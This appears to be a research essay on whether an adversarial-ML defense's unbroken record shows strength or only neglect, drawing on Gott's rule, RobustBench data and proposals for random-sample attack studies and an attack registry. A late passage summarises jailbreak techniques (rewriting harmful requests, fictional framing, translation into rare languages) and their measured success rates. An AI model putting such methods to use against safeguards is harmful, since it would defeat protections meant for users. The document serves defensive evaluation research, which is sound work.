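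Experts may also have looked at the defense and given up without publishing anything, in which case it has had more exposure than the record suggests. Suppose unpublished attempts raise the chance of an attack from 20% to 40%. The chance that the defense is strong then rises from 12% to 15%, so even a lot of unpublished work adds little confidence in this range.

Successful attacks can also go unpublished, since breaking one defense is seldom enough for a paper. If half of those who break a defense never publish, then in the case with a 95% chance of attack, about 515 weak defenses still look unbroken instead of 130. The chance that a defense that looks unbroken is strong drops from 43% to 16%.

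With these numbers, unpublished breaks weaken the argument from age far more than unpublished failed attacks strengthen it, though the real rates are unknown. This is because unpublished failures matter only if they make attacks more common than we assumed, while unpublished breaks remove the reason to treat a lack of published breaks as evidence of strength. A defense that nobody has examined would also have no published breaks. If we know only that a defense is old, our confidence in it should probably change little.

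### Gott's rule

Some people have argued that you can predict how much longer something will last from its age alone. In 1993 Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, published a rule for doing this in *Nature*.

The rule assumes that we are equally likely to observe the thing at any point in its life, so there is a 50% chance that we are observing it in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the life has passed, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. There is therefore a 50% chance that the thing will last for another one-third to three times its present age. The same reasoning gives a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

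The physicist Carlton Caves retells Gott's best-known example in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott saw the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The rule gives a defense that has gone unbroken for three years a 50% chance of lasting another one to nine years, and a 95% chance of lasting another four weeks to 117 years. These odds are the same whether a hundred experts have attacked the defense or none have.

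Caves objects that Gott dismisses gathering and weighing information about the thing whose duration is being predicted. In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that both of the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed and that nothing justifies applying it indiscriminately.

Suppose 20% of unbroken defenses break each year, whatever their age. Gott's rule gives a one-week-old defense a 50% chance of breaking within the next week, but the true chance is about 0.4%. It gives a 20-year-old defense a 50% chance of lasting another 20 years, but the true chance is about 1%. The assumption about random moments can be correct on average over defenses of all ages and still give bad predictions for a defense whose age we know.

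The assumption that the moment of observation is not special is also doubtful for defenses. Gott's visit made no difference to the Berlin Wall, but people often look up a defense because they are about to put it in a product. If attackers then take an interest, the moment is special, and the time the defense has gone unbroken is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

### The Lindy effect

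The Lindy effect is the observation that things which do not wear out, such as technologies, tend to have more life ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, gives an exact version in which the expected remaining life is proportional to the present age. If T is the lifetime, t the present age and k a constant, then

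E[T − t | T > t] = k × t

The paper shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law, so a few last far longer than the rest. The hazard is (1 + 1/k)/t, which makes it a fifth as high at ten years as at two. Gott's rule is similar, with a hazard of 1/t.

In some cases, though, the hazard stays constant. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) compares the power law with a constant, or "memoryless", hazard. It concludes that extinction is memoryless for the artiodactyls, the group of hoofed mammals that includes deer and cattle. The test plots the surviving share on different scales to see which gives the straightest line.

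An analyst could make the same plots for defenses, but the few dozen known breaks would probably not be enough to tell the curves apart. Even a perfect power-law fit would do little to distinguish strength from neglect, because either can make the hazard fall.

The usual examples of long-lived things also differ from defenses in how neglect affects them. Gott applied his rule to New York plays. A play closes when audiences stop coming, and a technology disappears when people stop using it, so surviving for decades means people kept choosing it. An unbroken defense's recorded lifetime continues even if everyone forgets the defense.

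The Lindy effect could justify trusting an old defense if competent attackers had kept trying to break it throughout its life. But then the attacks would be the evidence, and counting them would be better than relying on the defense's age.

### Adversarial training's record

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and co-authors proposed, is the best case of a defense that has lasted under heavy attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the aim as

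min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's settings and L a measure of its error. The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that raises L the most, and the outer part trains the network to keep L low under that change. If the inner search always found the worst change, a low L would guarantee that no allowed attack could cause a large error. In practice the search is approximate, so the guarantee does not hold.

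Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. It reached similar levels of error each time, with no outliers. The search used the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the image would change the error. They conjectured that other attackers relying on gradients would not do significantly better, a prediction that later attackers could test.

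The main claim was about CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker knows everything about the network and may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against their strongest attack of this kind.

They also invited attacks through their *cifar10 challenge* (2017). They kept the trained network secret at first, then released it in December 2017 with a public leaderboard. The first attack listed against the released network reduced its accuracy to 47.04%. In August 2018, Tianhang Zheng lowered that to 44.71%.

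*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reached 44.03% with an attack that targets each wrong answer in turn. In March 2020, AutoAttack reached 44.04% and *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon) reported 44.00%.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First entry on the leaderboard | 47.04% |
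| August 2018 | Zheng | 44.71% |
| October 2019 | Gowal and colleagues | 44.03% |
| March 2020 | Croce and Hein (AutoAttack) | 44.04% |
| March 2020 | Tashiro and colleagues | 44.00% |

Over 27 months, attackers lowered the figure by about three points, mostly in the first nine months. The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference between 44.03% and 44.00% is about three images. Tashiro and colleagues needed 3,000 search steps per image, compared with 180,000 for the attack by Gowal and colleagues, so the results barely changed even as the attacks became much more efficient. That pattern is better evidence of strength than the absence of a recorded break. If these attacks could expose a large weakness, one of them probably would have done so.

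Most of these attacks use gradients, so they are far from independent, and the discount for shared methods applies. But AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, which on its own left the network with 53.10% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an attack without gradients does better than one with them, because the defense may be hiding its gradients instead of removing its weaknesses. Here the attack without gradients did worse, as expected if the defense doesn't hide its gradients.

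Researchers have attacked close relatives of this network too. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested a newer attack on nearly 50 defended networks, many of them adversarially trained. The new attack beat AutoAttack on every one, but by only 0.1 points on average. The same attack had won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams. Few other defenses have faced so many attackers.

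A good record for one version of a defense does not automatically apply to its other versions. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask its gradients under some settings.

Whether adversarial training has been broken depends on how large a drop in accuracy counts as a break. The paper reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Zheng's attack pushed it below that after 14 months. An analyst who counts any drop below the reported figure would record a survival time of 14 months, while one who allows a few points would treat the defense as right-censored at more than nine years. I find the second reading more sensible, because Mądry and colleagues had measured the 46% against particular attacks, and stronger attacks lowered it by only two points.

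The record is evidence that accuracy will not fall far below 44% under this threat model, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of change to an image. Athalye and colleagues point out that training against one measure of change gives only limited protection under others.

### What RobustBench shows now

In April 2026, RobustBench listed the network at 44.04% accuracy under attack, the same as in 2020, and ranked it 79th of 98 defended networks in its category. The top network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and kept 73.71% accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Researchers have improved a great deal on the original network, mostly by refining its method.

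This protection comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design, and the defended networks were on average about 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

RobustBench lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The two figures are identical for 82 of the 98 networks. Either nobody has managed to beat AutoAttack on those networks or nobody has seriously tried, and the table doesn't show which. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, asked outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that new defenses would not simply be tuned to pass the standard test.

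Stronger or more tailored attacks have sometimes lowered the figure. In four cases, it fell by between 2 and 11 points. One of the four is MeanSparse, a component that its inventors added to the top network. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack that took the component into account, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly lower than without it.

Critics have also questioned whether the test is realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes at this size are large enough for even simple detectors to flag almost all of them. The scores could therefore be too pessimistic for a system with a detector, unless the attacker also adapts to the detector.

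### Certified defenses

The proof behind a certified defense covers one image at a time. A program checks whether any allowed change to the image could alter the network's answer. If none could, that image is safe from every attack within the threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Proofs and attacks bound the true robust accuracy from opposite sides, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains. The share of images classified correctly with a proof of robustness is a lower bound, because no attack can push accuracy below it. The accuracy that remains under the best known attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it further.

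One of the 98 networks on RobustBench has both a proven lower bound on its accuracy under attack and an upper bound from actual attacks. It provably classifies 32.24% of the images correctly under any allowed attack, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 points. Mądry and colleagues' network has only an upper bound, of about 44%. Years of attacks make it unlikely that the true figure is much lower, but they can't rule it out.

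The proof gives us the same reason to believe the 32.24% figure now as it did on the day of publication, and it would do so even if nobody had ever attacked the certified network. In terms of Bayes' rule, s is already close to 1 for that claim, so a long unbroken record adds almost nothing to our confidence.

The claim is modest because the certified network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images, compared with 87.14% for the adversarially trained network. Most users would prefer the adversarially trained network even though it has no proof, since its accuracy under the best known attacks is about the same as the certified network's accuracy without an attack.

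Certified defenses do better on easier problems. The most robust network that Croce and Hein tested on handwritten digits had a proven accuracy of 93.32% and kept 93.96% under attack. The gap is wider for a defense for pictures of clothing listed by robust-ml, which has a proven accuracy of 69.3% and kept 73.4% under attack, so a stronger attack could still lower its accuracy by about four points.

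A proof covers a mathematical description of the network, and the program that people run may not match it. Computers round numbers, so a calculation that is correct on paper can be slightly wrong in practice. The checking program may contain a bug, or a company may install the network in a system that processes images in a way the proof does not cover. An attacker could exploit any of these without contradicting the theorem.

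Exposure therefore still matters for the code, although confidence in it starts much higher. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an implementation has a serious mistake. If five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of finding such a mistake, all found nothing, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. Five years in which nobody examined the code would leave it at 5%.

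## Data that could separate strength from neglect

A long unbroken record would be much easier to interpret if we knew how many competent outsiders had attacked the defense and how often such attackers miss a flaw. Researchers could find out both for a whole group of defenses by choosing targets at random, so that neither fame nor visible flaws affect the choice.

### Sixty defenses drawn at random

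The researchers would first define a set, such as every image defense that appeared as a preprint between 2016 and 2023 and has no published break. The 1,652 candidate papers behind AutoAdvExBench would be a good starting list. The researchers could shuffle the list and check papers in order until they had 60 that belonged to the set. Checking each paper would exclude the list's false positives.

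Before attacking anything, the researchers would fix the version of each defense and write down what counts as a break, because the definition can greatly change the result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated published findings from psychology, economics and related fields, and measured success in 13 ways. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. Researchers who defined a break after seeing their results could choose the definition that supported the conclusion they wanted.

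They would also have to decide what to tell the attackers. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers know everything about a defense except secrets, such as an encryption key, that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system.

Each defense then gets the same budget, say 20 expert hours, eight times what Carlini spent on the honeypot defense. The researchers assign attackers to defenses at random, and an attacker stops only when the defense breaks or the hours run out. Every unbroken defense is therefore censored at 20 hours, which avoids the informative censoring that can arise when attackers choose when to give up.

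Finally, the researchers publish all 60 results. Suppose 48 of the defenses broke, or 80%. A standard 95% interval for a share p among n cases, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 48 of 60 defenses were broken, the interval for the break rate would be about 68% to 88%. With four times as many defenses and the same break rate, the interval would be half as wide, roughly 74% to 85%.

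Because the defenses were drawn at random, the result applies to the whole set, including defenses that no attacker would have chosen. The result is the share that attackers like these can break in 20 hours each, and they might break more with more time.

The same data can test whether a long unbroken record indicates greater strength. It does not if old unbroken defenses break as often as young ones under the same budget. The researchers could also compare defenses of similar age by whether outsiders had attacked them before. Suppose 30 of the 60 had survived such attacks and the other 30 had never been attacked by outsiders. If 21 of the first group and 27 of the second now broke, the break rates would be 70% and 90%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 40 points, so a study of this size could detect only large effects.

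Asking experts to predict each result before the attacks begin would be useful. In the project that repeated published findings, two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). If experts can also tell which defenses will break just by reading the papers, attackers who choose targets the same way are probably causing attention bias. Analysts could use the predictions to adjust for it.

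### Planted flaws

The 12 defenses that held might be strong, or the attackers might have missed a flaw. Researchers can estimate how often attackers miss flaws by giving them defenses with known flaws planted in them.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues developed a version of this for image defenses in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They keep most of a defended network but replace its last layer with one trained on a new task, chosen so that each test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the allowed limits. Any sufficiently strong attack should find these examples.

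They then tested the attacks that inventors had used to evaluate 13 published defenses. In 11 cases the attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. They also tried random changes on each altered network, because a test that random changes can pass is too easy to reveal much about an attack.

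In the study of 60 defenses, the researchers could mix in 20 doctored ones without telling the attackers which they were. They should build these from defenses that have withstood heavy attack, so that the planted flaw is probably the only one within reach. Suppose the attackers find 18 of the 20, a catch rate of 90%. Since

share that broke = share that is weak × catch rate

the share that is weak is 0.80/0.90, or about 89%.

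This also helps in judging the 12 defenses that held. About 53 of the 60 defenses would be weak, and the attackers broke 48, so about five of the 12 would be weak defenses they failed to break. The other seven or so would be strong. Withstanding the attack therefore raises the chance that a defense is strong from 11% to about 56%.

With only 20 planted flaws, finding 18 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. At a catch rate of 97%, about 82% of the defenses would be weak, and at 80% all of them would be. If the attackers found 90 of 100 planted flaws, the estimated share of weak defenses would narrow to between 85% and 97%, before allowing for the error from sampling only 60 defenses.

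A harder problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. If attackers catch 90% of the planted flaws but only 82% of the real ones, the share of defenses that are weak is about 98%, not 89%. To make the planted flaws more realistic, researchers could use mistakes that inventors made and fixed before publication. But those mistakes may be among the easier ones to find, since the inventors noticed them.

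A second team offers a partial check that doesn't need planted flaws. Suppose two teams independently attack the same 20 defenses. Both teams break 13 of them, and only one team breaks each of three others. The reasoning that ecologists use to estimate how often surveys detect toads gives each team a catch rate of 26/29, or about 90%. This figure will be too high if some real flaws are hard for everyone to find.

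### Defenses that drop out

Random selection is less useful if many of the selected defenses never get attacked. The project that repeated published findings had a similar problem. It chose papers at random, but researchers could attempt only the studies they had the resources and expertise to repeat. Of 1,500 eligible papers, they started 198 and finished 164. Psychology's share rose from about 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the finished ones, and the paper acknowledges possible selection effects.

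For image defenses, the main reason a defense would go untested is that its code no longer runs. If the researchers can't run 20 of their 60 defenses and the attackers break 32 of the other 40, the attackers have broken 80% of those they tried. But the breakable share of all 60 could be anywhere from 53% to 87%, depending on how many of the 20 untested defenses are breakable.

Rebuilding the missing code would narrow that range but could introduce mistakes. The Center for Open Science reports that when researchers reran the original analyses of published papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers with shared data and code, but only 38% of those whose data they had to reconstruct from public sources. Some of those failures may have come from the reconstruction, so a study of defenses should ask the inventors to check any rebuilt code and report its results separately.

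Another option is to choose a narrower set from the start. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Neves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to repeat at least 60 biomedical experiments from 20 years of Brazilian articles, limited to experiments that use a set of common laboratory methods. A study of defenses could similarly sample only those whose code runs. It would be more likely to finish, but its break rate would apply only to defenses with working code.

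### How far AI agents lower the cost

If experts spent up to 20 hours on each of the 60 real and 20 doctored defenses, the total could reach 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person. AI agents are far cheaper. At $3.74 per defense, the highest price in the March 2025 version of AutoAdvExBench, 80 attempts would cost about $300. Carlini and colleagues needed 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to run an agent on the benchmark's 75 defenses.

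Those agents missed a lot, and the weaker the attacker, the more the estimate depends on the planted flaws. If agents break 22 of 60 defenses (37%) and find 40% of the planted flaws, the estimated weak share is 92%. If their true catch rate is 50%, the weak share is 73%.

A better design would combine the two. Suppose agents attack 600 randomly drawn defenses and break 240, or 40%. Experts then spend 20 hours on each of 60 defenses drawn at random from the 360 that remain, and break 40 of them. The estimated breakable share is

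0.40 + 0.60 × 40/60 = 0.80

The estimate is still 80%, but its 95% interval shrinks from 68–88% to about 73–87% with no increase in the experts' budget. Better agents leave fewer defenses for the experts to sample from, which reduces the remaining uncertainty. Newer agents can probably also do more of the tedious work of getting old code to run.

People would still have to check whether each reported break stayed within the threat model. This could become the largest expense, because 240 automated breaks at half an hour each would take 120 hours.

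### What a registry should record

A random sample covers one group of defenses at one time. To keep the information current, researchers would need a registry where anyone who attacks a defense records the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

The closest recent projects collect reports of flaws. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems, covering the system affected, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, introduced an open-source system that can send one report to several companies and databases. In July 2026 it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

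FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. A failed attack is none of these, so the system could make the record of breaks more complete without distinguishing defenses that withstood attacks from defenses that nobody attacked.

Other proposals concern how researchers should report attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting results at each, along with the stopping rule, who or what judged success, and any dependence between attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) asks for similar details, as well as what access the attacker had and any calls to other models.

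Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show why such details matter. Against one small model, a method that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request succeeded on 64% of requests, while a method that uses fictional scenarios succeeded on 32%. But the first could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both were limited to five answers, and the first to a single line of search, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

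The definition of success mattered even more. Translating requests into less widely used languages appeared to work 96% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but worked 2.7% of the time when another language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were.

A registry entry for a failed attack might look like this (the defense is invented):

| Field | Example |
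|---|---|
| Defense and version | An image filter, code released in March 2023 |
| Dates | Preprint February 2023; attack 4–15 May 2026 |
| Attackers | Two named researchers with no ties to the inventors |
| Skill | Had broken six published image defenses between them |
| Effort | 20 expert hours, 45 hours on one graphics processor, $60 of AI agent use |
| Access | Full code and the trained network |
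| Kind of attack | Two methods, both adapted to this defense |
| What would count as a break | Accuracy under attack below 40% |
| Result | Accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, so the defense held |
| Reason for stopping | Ran out of hours with one idea untested |

The last field shows whether the attackers thought they had run out of ideas. "Could not get the code to run" would also be a useful entry, because it means nobody really attacked the defense.

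The form has to stay short. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. More detail helps the people who receive a report, but a long form discourages people from sending one. Someone whose attack failed has even less reason to fill in a long form.

Attackers should therefore open an entry before they start, as medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients. If they lose interest, the unfinished entry at least shows that somebody tried. Conferences could also adopt registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study for its question and methods before anyone knows the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes these as a useful way to get more null results published in psychology. A team whose plan to attack 60 randomly chosen defenses was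 accepted would have a publication even if most of the defenses held.

### Patches and working attacks

Inventors may repair a defense as soon as somebody breaks it and object that the published result is out of date. The study should report the result for the version chosen at the start, then allow each inventor one repair, which gets another 20 hours of attack. Without this limit, repeated repairs to a single defense could use up the whole budget. If inventors repaired 30 of the 48 broken defenses and attackers broke 24 of those again, readers would learn that most repairs fail too.

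Publishing working attacks is a more serious concern, though less so for academic defenses that nobody uses. For a filter on a popular chatbot, the registry could report the outcome and the effort but leave out the attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Developers would leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

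Longpre and Appel suggest a central office that would send reports to the affected companies first and to the public after a delay. A registry that used such delays should record the date of the attack as well as the date of disclosure, or each delay would make a defense seem to have lasted longer than it did.

A list of defenses that nobody has attacked could also help criminals look for easy targets. A registry might keep the entries for defenses in use private until someone has tested them. If it hid those entries permanently, users could not tell which of their defenses had been attacked.

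### How to word the statistics

For the invented cohort of ten defenses, a conventional summary would be:

> Three-year survival was 56%.

With the attack records, an analyst could write:

An estimated 56% of these defenses had no published break three years after their preprints. Outsiders attacked six of the ten. They broke four after 2 to 30 expert hours and failed to break two after 40 and 400 hours. We found no record of an attack on the other four.

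The second version is longer, but readers can see how much of the 56% comes from defenses that nobody tested. "No published break" is also more accurate than "survival", which suggests that someone tried to break them.

Likewise, for a single defense, "unbroken for three years" could become "no published break as of December 2026, and no recorded outside attack". If a random-sample study exists, the analyst should add its result: "Attackers given 20 hours each broke 80% of a random sample of such defenses (95% interval 68% to 88%)." Anyone considering an untested defense could then estimate how likely it is to break under its first serious attack.
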